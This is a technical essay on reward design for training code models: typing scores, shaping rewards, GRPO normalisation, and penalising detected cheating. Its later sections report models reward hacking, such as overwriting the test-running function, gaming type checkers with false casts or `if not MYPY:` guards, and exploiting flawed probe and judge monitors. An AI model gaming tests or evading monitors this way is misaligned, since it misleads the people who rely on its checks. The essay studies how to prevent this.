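The analyser loop produced nearly half as many warnings as best-of-four. But its code was no less complex, and a language-model judge, Claude Opus 5.5, scored it half a point lower for readability and maintainability. The loop scored lower than best-of-four on all four models that Kadam tested, by 0.17 to 0.54 points. Reinforcement learning on warnings and tests also reduced warnings by about a third, while complexity and the judge's score stayed within the margin of error. Across several such measures, this training gave Kadam's models little advantage over best-of-four except fewer warnings.

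The loop did not necessarily make code worse, since the judge rated its code above a single program on three of the four models. A second judge, from another company, agreed with the first about best-of-four on three models, and two human raters found a difference of 0.14 points, within the margin of error. The safest reading is that the warnings fell much more than the code improved.

In a larger comparison with similar results, Kadam ran 66 published methods on Gemma 4 31B, and only one clearly beat best-of-n on the main measure it was designed to improve. Chance alone would produce about two such wins in 66 comparisons. Of the 29 security methods, 23 led to fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n did, but only 6 produced more programs that both worked and passed security tests.

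Kadam's measures are not fully independent of each other. SonarQube, which counted the warnings, also imports reports from the analysers that drove the loop, so its counts favour the loop. Even an independent measure is useful only if someone has checked it against what people want from the code. In one study that Kadam cites, language-model judges' readability scores for Python had almost no correlation with human ratings. Kadam's own judge did much better, with a correlation of 0.79 with Kadam's ratings of 440 programs.

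How independent a check is also depends on what the reward contains. Pyrefly's strict coverage would be a good check on REAL because it would reveal increased use of `Any`, which REAL's reward does not penalise. If the reward already included mypy's coverage figure, Pyrefly would be a much weaker check, since a false cast or a wrong but precise annotation can satisfy both tools. Hidden callers would then be more informative, because a model cannot satisfy them just by writing more annotations.

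## Language-server feedback: adding a typing score to the reward

REAL rewards a program once, after the model has finished writing it. Coding agents work in many small steps, such as looking up a function or renaming a variable, and a trainer could reward each step separately. In *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (October 2025, revised May 2026), Yifan Zhang proposes taking these rewards from a language server, the program that supplies a code editor with error messages, definitions and renames. His reward formula has no term for `Any`, but the effect of adding one is easy to work out.

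### The proposed step reward

After each step, Zhang's software records what the language server reports about the code and turns it into a number called the potential:

potential = −0.5 × D + 0.4 × S + 0.1 × A

- D is the number of diagnostics, such as type errors.
- S, between 0 and 1, measures whether the software can safely apply a planned edit, for example without conflicts. It has nothing to do with type safety or memory safety.
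- A, between 0 and 1, is the software's confidence that it has found the piece of code the agent meant.

The reward for a step is the change in the potential, minus a penalty if a tool failed:

step reward = g × new potential − old potential − 0.5 × E

E is 1 after a tool failure and 0 otherwise. The discount g is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The weights shown here come from Zhang's two worked examples, which use g = 1. In the first, an agent renames a function. Diagnostics fall from five to two, S rises from 0 to 1, and A rises from 0.70 to 0.94, so the reward is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024 = 1.924. In the second, nothing improves and the edit runs into a conflict, so the reward is −0.5.

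The software exists, and Zhang has used it while developing it, but the paper reports no training run or benchmark. It offers two propositions. The first is that the same code, tool version and request always produce the same record, so anyone can recompute a reward later. The second, which follows directly from the formula, is that with g = 1, a step never gets a negative reward if it worsens none of the three numbers and causes no tool failure. Neither proposition shows that a model would learn to write better code.

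A fall in the number of diagnostics counts only if both measurements cover the same part of the project, so an agent can't gain by checking the whole project first and a single clean function afterwards.

The formula doesn't penalize the use of `Any`. The shipping function from the first section has one type error. Declaring `shipping: Any` removes the error and earns 0.5, the same as the correct repair, `int(shipping)`. A trainer could subtract w × U from the potential, where U is the number of escape hatches in the code. The correct repair would still earn 0.5, but `Any` would earn 0.5 − w, which is zero if w is 0.5. Where one `Any` hides several errors, w would have to be larger. Counting every expression of type `Any`, as mypy's report does, would help because the penalty would then grow as `Any` spreads through the code.

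### What a potential can change

Rewards for intermediate steps can lead an agent to collect reward without reaching its goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a well-known case from 1998. An agent learning to ride a bicycle got a reward for riding towards its goal but no punishment for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. An agent that earned a point for every `Any` it replaced with a precise type could similarly write an `Any`, replace it, and start again.

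In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that a model gains nothing from such loops if the extra reward for each step is a difference in potential, g × new − old. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, only this kind of extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. Zhang's reward has this form, apart from the penalty for tool failures.

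The reason is that almost everything cancels. Suppose an agent takes T steps and the potentials along the way are P₀, P₁, …, P_T. A reward after n steps counts gⁿ times as much as one at the start, so the extra rewards add up to

(g·P₁ − P₀) + g(g·P₂ − P₁) + … + g^(T−1)(g·P_T − P_(T−1)) = g^T·P_T − P₀

The potentials in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The initial potential P₀ is the same for every attempt at a task, so it can't favour one attempt over another, but the final potential can. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two ways to finish. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Unless the discount is very small, the agent learns to choose the ending with no reward. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero whenever an attempt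 ends.

For a typing score, this remedy removes the preference the trainer wanted. Suppose the potential is 0.2 × type coverage, g is 1, and two agents start from the same file with 50% coverage. Both agents' final code passes all tests.

| | Extra reward, final potential kept | Extra reward, final potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves coverage at 50% | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |
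| Agent raises coverage to 100% | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |

In the last column, the second agent earns 0.1 for its better types and loses it again when it finishes. Potential-based rewards like this can speed up learning, because an agent finds out sooner which steps are promising. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, these rewards have the same effect as starting with better estimates of how much each action is worth. But they can't make a model prefer `int` to `Any` if the original reward is the same for both. With GRPO, they may not even speed up learning. If the trainer adds up each attempt's rewards and compares only the totals, both agents' totals are 0.1 lower and the comparison doesn't change.

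If the final potential stays in the reward, it acts as a bonus on the finished program and changes what the model learns to aim for. A penalty on escape hatches has to change that goal.

Zhang describes the reward as guidance rather than a replacement for success at the task, and warns that the penalty for tool failures may change which behaviour is best. The diagnostics term may also change this, by Grześ's argument, because the proposal does not set the final potential to zero. With the example weights, finishing with two fewer diagnostics adds 1 to the reward. If the task reward is the share of tests passed, passing every test instead of none adds the same amount, so an agent might delete working code to remove the errors reported in it.

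### Weighing types against tests

A trainer who wants precise types therefore has to decide how much weight to give them relative to correctness. Suppose that, for the same task, a correct program passes all ten tests with 50% type coverage, while a faulty program passes nine with full coverage.

| Design | Reward | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.8 × tests + 0.2 × coverage | 0.90 | 0.92 |
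| Gate | the same, but coverage counts only if all tests pass | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Tie-break | 0.95 × tests + 0.05 × coverage | 0.975 | 0.905 |
| Capped bonus | 0.8 × tests + 0.2 × coverage, with no credit for coverage above 80% | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With the weighted sum, the faulty program scores higher because its extra 50 points of coverage add 0.10, while the failed test subtracts only 0.08. Equal weights, which REAL appears to use, would widen the gap, giving the faulty program 0.95 and the correct one 0.75. For this pair, the correct program scores higher whenever the weight on coverage is below one sixth.

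Giving the typing score only to programs that pass every test reverses the result. The faulty program keeps its partial credit for the nine tests it passes but gets nothing for its types. However, the model then learns about typing only from tasks it can solve, so a weak model may learn very little.

OpenTau can compare type errors first and typedness second because it chooses among finished candidates. A training reward has to be a single number, so using coverage as a tie-break means giving it a weight too small to outweigh one test. If the weights on coverage and the fraction of tests passed add up to 1, the coverage weight must be below 1/11 for ten tests and below 1/101 for a hundred. Unlike the gate, a tie-break also rewards good types in programs that fail.

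The cap puts the correct program ahead here only because its coverage isn't much lower than the faulty program's. With 30% coverage, the correct program would score 0.86 and lose to the faulty program's 0.88. A cap is useful because it lets a program that has to call an untyped library get full credit with a few `Any`s left. Once coverage reaches the threshold, hiding the remaining `Any`s behind false casts or diluting them further earns no extra reward. The cap works well with a gate on the tests because each addresses a problem the other doesn't.

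Masud and colleagues recommend gates over weighted sums that let a secondary score make up for failed tests. Fixed weighted sums are common in the work they surveyed, but researchers rarely report putting the components on a common scale first. Masud and colleagues also suggest reporting how sensitive results are to the weights.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared weights and gates directly in *GDPO*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The length reward resembles a capped bonus, because shortening an answer further earns nothing more. It was also much easier to earn than the correctness reward. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers to AIME competition problems exceeded the limit, while cutting it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

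They then added a gate so that only correct answers could receive the length reward. With GRPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. Adding annotations may also be easier for a model than fixing a bug, so a low weight on typing could be just as ineffective at putting tests first.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the model on coding problems with rewards for passing tests and for length, then added a reward for running without errors. With GRPO, the addition reduced the share of programs with errors on all four test sets, for example from 14.1% to 3.9% on CodeContests. The share of tests passed rose slightly on three sets and fell slightly on one. With the researchers' own algorithm, also called GDPO, the share of tests passed fell on all four sets, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. An automatic check can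 therefore be added to the reward with little loss in tests passed, although this one, unlike a typing score, checked something that tests also require.

### How GRPO magnifies a small penalty

All of this arithmetic concerns the reward, but GRPO doesn't use the reward directly. It turns each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes a program more or less likely. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the formula:

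advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight programs for a task and all pass every test. Six have full type coverage and two have 80%. The reward is given by the penalty formula from the first section, test score − λ × (1 − coverage).

1. With λ = 0.5, the six programs get 1.0 and the two get 0.9. The mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation 0.0433.
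2. The advantages are 0.025 / 0.0433 = 0.58 for the six and −0.075 / 0.0433 = −1.73 for the two.
3. With λ = 0.01, the rewards are 1.0 and 0.998. The mean is 0.9995 and the standard deviation 0.000866.
4. The advantages are 0.0005 / 0.000866 = 0.58 and −0.0015 / 0.000866 = −1.73.

The penalty is fifty times smaller, but the update is the same. The test score is equal for all eight programs, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. The remaining differences and the standard deviation are both proportional to λ, so λ cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derived the same result in *APR* for a penalty on needlessly long reasoning. In practice, GRPO adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so a penalty's effect does shrink once the differences it causes are about as small as that constant.

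If six programs passed and two failed, a plain pass/fail reward would give the same advantages, 0.58 and −1.73. GRPO therefore discourages a program with 80% coverage in a group where everything passes as strongly as it would discourage a program that failed in the group with two failures.

The size of a coverage shortfall can also cancel out. If seven programs have full coverage and one has less, that one gets an advantage of −2.65 whether its coverage is 50% or 99%. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two programs per group, only the sign of the difference between their rewards remains. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) warns that this normalization amplifies noise when rewards are close together. Coverage figures are exact, but a small difference between two of them may reflect only how often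 each program mentions the same variable.

λ matters again when some programs fail. Suppose four of eight programs fail every test but have full coverage, and the other four pass, two with full coverage and two with 80%. The table gives the difference in advantage between a passing program with full coverage and one with 80%.

| Group | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight programs pass | 2.31 | 2.31 |
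| Four pass and four fail | 0.21 | 0.004 |

Under GRPO, a small λ thus makes typing a tie-breaker. The typing score has its full effect when all the programs in a group are equally correct, and very little otherwise. A trainer may want this, but the influence of typing then grows as the model improves and more groups contain only programs that pass every test, even if λ stays fixed.

Bay and Yearick calculated that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect. If a typing penalty were added to a pass/fail reward, the model would learn only about types from such groups.

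Adding a typing score to the reward does most harm when every program in a group is wrong, because the update then favours well-typed wrong programs, including empty ones. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) analyses this problem for length penalties and solves it by applying the penalty only to correct answers. The equivalent for typing is to add the score only when a program passes the tests. If every program in a group fails, they all get the same reward and the group has no effect on the update.

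GRPO can also discourage a correct program in a group that contains both correct and incorrect programs. For example, a group might have six correct programs with full coverage, one correct program with 50% coverage, and one program that fails every test. With λ = 0.5, the program with 50% coverage gets a reward of 0.75, which is below the group's mean of 0.84, so its advantage is −0.28. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, observed this effect while training a mathematics model with a reward for short answers. Once more than two thirds of a group's answers were correct, training began to discourage long correct answers.

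### Ways to keep the penalty small

Several changes to GRPO let the trainer control the strength of the penalty again. For the group in which all eight programs pass, they give these advantages to the six fully typed programs and the two with 80% coverage:

| Method | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.58 and −1.73 | 0.58 and −1.73 |
| No division by the standard deviation | 0.025 and −0.075 | 0.0005 and −0.0015 |
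| Separate scaling, weights applied afterwards | 0.29 and −0.87 | 0.006 and −0.017 |
| Only groups with both passing and failing programs | no update | no update |
| No negative advantage for correct programs | 0.58 and 0 | 0.58 and 0 |

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports better results without the division when rewards were dense and noisy. But Liu and colleagues got worse results without it when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right output format. After training with ordinary GRPO, 76.3% of the model's answers had the right format. Without the division, the average over five runs was 0%, although the calls were nearly as accurate. A trainer who drops the division could similarly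 find that the model doesn't learn to improve its typing score.

Liu and colleagues' GDPO algorithm scales each reward separately within the group before applying the weights. It then rescales the weighted sum over the whole batch, which doesn't cancel the weights within any one group. On the tool-calling task, 80.7% of answers had the right format. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also applies its weight after GRPO has scaled the rewards, but for a different purpose. When only one program in a group falls short, scaling still cancels the size of the fault, but a weight of 0.01 keeps the effect small.

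A trainer can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers this for models that recommend products and are rewarded based on how many people named an item. When GRPO divided by each group's standard deviation, one vote out of 40 could count as much as all 40. In one run, training broke down after about 850 steps. A second model, which had an additional control on length, trained normally and benefited from dividing by group, so the distortion isn't always serious.

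DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards uniform groups, but descriptions differ on what counts as uniform. Bay and Yearick say it discards groups whose rewards are all equal, so it would keep a group of correct programs with different coverage. Chang and colleagues keep only groups with both correct and incorrect answers. Their version gives λ a consistent meaning, but the model no longer learns about types from the tasks it has mastered, where it has the most room to work on them. In their tests, GRPO needed 250 steps to match the accuracy that DAPO reached in 50. They attribute this to DAPO's mild penalty for overlong answers, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of discarding groups.

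Vollmer's remedy is to set any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero, so that training still encourages the best-typed programs but never discourages a correct one. One model trained this way improved from 12.1% to 33.3% on a set of competition problems. A model Vollmer trained before finding this remedy reached 42.4% on the same problems, but its training data was different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the remedy's effect. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) instead chooses a penalty small enough that a typical correct answer keeps a non-negative advantage, but this can fail when every answer in the group is correct.

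The capped bonus needs no change to GRPO. If all eight programs pass with at least 80% coverage, their rewards are identical, so GRPO has no small difference to magnify. But if one of the eight had 79% coverage, its advantage would still be −2.65. A trainer could soften this by rounding coverage to the nearest ten points, so that 79% counts as 80%.

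## Penalising detected cheating during training: an experiment on LeetCode problems

A penalty on escape hatches applies to everything the detector flags, which will include some legitimate code. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a penalty for typing, but Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested one for another kind of cheating. They trained a small language model on programming problems with a loophole in the scoring and penalised the programs that a detector flagged. The task, model and loophole differ from those of a typing reward, so anything their results suggest about `Any` is an inference.

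### The loophole and three remedies

The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote Python solutions to medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all its tests. However, a program with a wrong answer could pass by replacing the function that ran the tests with one of its own.

In a first pilot, the researchers trained the model with GRPO for 200 steps and drew 16 programs per problem. Before training, 0.09% of programs used the loophole or tried to. The model began to rely on it after about 80 to 100 steps. After training, 79% of its answers to test problems were cheats, and another 14% were correct solutions that replaced the test function anyway.

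The pilot compared three remedies:

- A penalty subtracts 3 from the reward of each flagged program, which cancels what it gained by passing.
- Screening leaves flagged programs out of the update, so training neither encourages nor discourages them.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that invites the model to exploit the loophole, then removes it afterwards. The hope is that the model cheats only when told to.

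Penalties and screening both need a detector to identify cheating. The researchers could label every cheat exactly because they also ran the real tests. They simulated worse detectors by flipping some of these labels at random. They also tried two realistic detectors, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) and a judge (another language model that reads the program).

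### Penalties against screening

In the pilot, the penalty and screening both worked when the labels were exact. About 0% of answers were cheats after training with the penalty and 0.9% after screening, and both models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. With a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time, the penalty left an average of 15% cheats, because one of the three runs failed. In most runs, the penalty or screening either stopped the cheating or let it rise to between 40% and 60%.

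Screening failed more often than the penalty, with cheating rising above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run. With the judge as detector, two of three screening runs failed.

When the detector made mistakes, penalties reduced coding ability more than screening did. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). This is probably because GRPO gives one reward to a whole program, so a false alarm under a penalty discourages everything in the program, including the parts that were right, whereas a false alarm under screening only removes the program from training.

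Inoculation prompting gave modest and uneven protection, and the prompt that protected best also reduced coding ability the most. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Countdown-Code*, which uses an arithmetic game where a model can solve the puzzle or edit the files that check it. Penalties and inoculation prompting both cut cheating below 20%, but the model's real success rate kept improving throughout training only with penalties.

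*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which covers the coding task and a medical one, reports that the best remedies matched training without a loophole. The larger study by Wong and colleagues is less encouraging. They count a run as cheating if cheats outnumber correct answers or if the model's answers become useless.

| | Pilot | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per setting | 3 | 10 |
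| Steps per run | 200 | 400 |
| No remedy | all runs cheated | all runs cheated |
| Screening with exact labels | 0.9% of answers were cheats | 4 of 10 runs cheated |
| Penalty with a probe | no run cheated | most runs cheated |

The probes are not quite comparable, because the pilot's probe was trained on examples of this specific loophole, while the probe in the last row of the larger study was trained on other kinds of deception. The screening result is more informative. If 40% of runs fail, three runs will all succeed about 22% of the time (0.6³), so the pilot could easily have missed the problem, and its runs were also shorter.

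Screening can fail even with a perfect detector because it removes only programs that pass by cheating. Programs that replaced the test function but also solved the problem stayed in the update and earned full reward, so the model learned to replace the function more often. Screening out programs that misuse `Any` could fail in the same way, because programs with a harmless `Any` would remain and training would reinforce its use.

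In some runs, the models also learned to exploit flaws in the probes and judges. The simulated detector's errors were random, so there was no pattern to learn. That may be why a simulated detector with 70% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as a judge that had scored 86% before training.

### When cheating still pays

Wong and colleagues compare the average reward for cheating with that for an honest attempt. With a 90% detector, a cheat earns 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed:

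0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time at the point when cheating usually takes off, and the detector wrongly flags one attempt in ten:

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The same sums for other detectors and success rates give this table:

| Detector accuracy | Cheating | Honest, 35% solved | Honest, 20% solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.1 |
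| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.65 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.05 | −0.4 |

Detector errors both raise the reward for cheating and lower the reward for honesty. The model solved about 20% of the training problems at the start, and at that rate cheating earns as much reward as honest work even with a 90% detector. Easier problems should therefore reduce cheating. When the model could already solve 49% of the problems, it cheated in 60% of the runs without a detector instead of all of them.

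Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 also lowers the average reward for cheating with a 90% detector, from 0.8 to −0.1. But in one setting, where the penalty grew with the detector's score and could reach twice the reward for passing, 40% of runs ended with the model writing useless programs, such as a function that returned its input unchanged. When the detector flags nearly every serious attempt at a problem, a trivial program that it doesn't flag has the highest reward in its group. Smaller penalties, at half the reward for passing, did not stop the cheating at all.

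A typing penalty could cause the same collapse on tasks where every serious attempt needs an `Any` and fails its tests. This is another reason to apply the penalty only to programs that pass.

### What a counter of Any gets wrong

Some cheats are easy to detect from their form. In *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, the cheat was a bare copy of a value from the prompt, and a simple text search would have worked as well as a probe. In Khalifa and colleagues' game, cheating requires editing a file in a way the task does not allow, so comparing the files before and after catches every case.

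A written-out `Any` is just as easy to find, but finding it does not settle whether the programmer should have used it. Suppose a model's programs contain 100 uses of `Any`, of which 30 are legitimate, for example because a value comes from an untyped library. The other 70 hide an error or save the trouble of working out a type. A flat penalty punishes all 100. As a detector of misuse, the counter is right 70 times out of 100, the same as a detector with 30% random errors, but it makes different mistakes:

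| Rule | Misuses penalised (of 70) | Legitimate uses penalised (of 30) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every `Any` | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Detector with 30% random errors | 49 | 9 | 70 |
| Count every `Any` outside boundary code | 60 | 6 | 84 |

The last row assumes that 24 of the legitimate uses and 10 of the misuses are in boundary code, where untyped data enters a program.

The counter misses no written-out `Any`, so it should suppress `Any` very effectively. All of its mistakes fall on programs that need one, and it makes them every time. Suppose a program passes all ten of its tests, for a reward of 1, but needs one `Any`, which costs 0.2. The model has three options:

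- It can keep the `Any` and score 0.8.
- It can leave out the feature that needs the `Any`. If one test covers that feature, the program scores 0.9.
- It can hide the `Any` behind a false cast and score 1.

The honest program ranks last. In the LeetCode experiment, random false alarms mostly added noise to training, but false alarms on a legitimate `Any` would consistently push the model towards a worse program.

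For their own task, Wong and colleagues recommend making detectors more sensitive, even if that causes more false alarms. One such change raised the share of cheats that a probe caught from 51% to 88%, and the share of non-cheating programs it flagged from about 10% to 40%. This advice probably doesn't apply to counting `Any`, because the counter already catches every written-out use and improving it means exempting the legitimate ones.

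### Allowances for legitimate uses

A scorer could recognise boundary code from a list of functions that return untyped data, such as Python's `json.loads`, and from mypy's record of which `Any`s come from libraries without types. In the example above, exempting this code cuts the number of wrongly penalised uses from 30 to 6 but leaves 10 misuses unpenalised.

A model could then try to make more of its code count as boundary code, for example by converting its own well-typed data to JSON text and parsing it again, which returns an `Any` that the scorer would exempt. The exemption should therefore apply only inside the function that reads the untyped data. That function should check the data at run time and return a precise type, and the scorer should penalise `Any` in its return type.

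The other option is the allowance already suggested for mypy's counts, based on a reference solution. How the scorer applies it matters a lot under GRPO. Suppose the reference contains three `Any`s and the model writes programs with two, three and five:

| `Any`s in the program | Penalty on the count | Penalty on the count minus the reference | Penalty on the excess only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
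| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Subtracting the reference count from every program's count doesn't help, because the differences between the programs stay the same. The program with two `Any`s still scores higher than the one with three, although it may have used a false cast to get there. Setting negative values to zero removes the incentive to go below the reference, so only the program with five `Any`s loses reward.

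The total number of `Any`s doesn't show whether they are in the right places. A program could use a cast to give the library's output a false type, then use its three allowed `Any`s on values whose types are obvious. Matching `Any`s by position would be stricter, but it works only where the task fixes the function signatures. It seems most practical to combine a boundary exemption inside functions with a comparison of their signatures against the reference.

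### How soon a model would game a typing score

Models don't always learn to cheat as readily as they did on the LeetCode problems. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to induce cheating with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The models, mainly Qwen 3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent cheats were genuine attempts at a solution that were wrong but passed weak tests.

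The model that cheated in every unprotected run on the standard set of LeetCode problems was a Qwen model. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models don't easily carry a tendency to cheat from one problem to another. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters used unfamiliar exploits without being prompted to in under 5% of cases, compared with about 25% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. The LeetCode task didn't require this generalisation, because the same trick worked on every problem.

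Escape hatches resemble the LeetCode loophole in this respect, since a cast or an `Any` works in almost any program. They are also far more common before reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen what a model already writes occasionally. If 0.09% of programs attempted to use the LeetCode loophole, about 1.4% of groups of 16 programs would contain an attempt. If a model put a needless cast in 5% of its programs, 56% of groups would contain one, and training could start to favour casts almost from the first step.

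The data a model is trained on before reinforcement learning also affects whether it learns to cheat. Only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly with reinforcement learning learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on solutions from a stronger model, of which 1.2% were cheats, and several began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data, cheating stayed near zero. Filtering out weak typing is harder, because public code is full of `Any`, casts and suppression comments, many of them legitimate.

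Rewarding code only for passing the type checker would therefore probably lead to more `Any` quite soon wherever the right type is hard to find. If `Any` were penalised, false casts would probably come next, since coding agents already use type assertions more than people do. Rarer tricks, such as hiding code from mypy behind `if not MYPY:`, might take much longer to appear or never appear. A trainer with limited time should block the common workarounds first, and count casts and suppression comments from the start of training, even if the reward does not yet penalise them.
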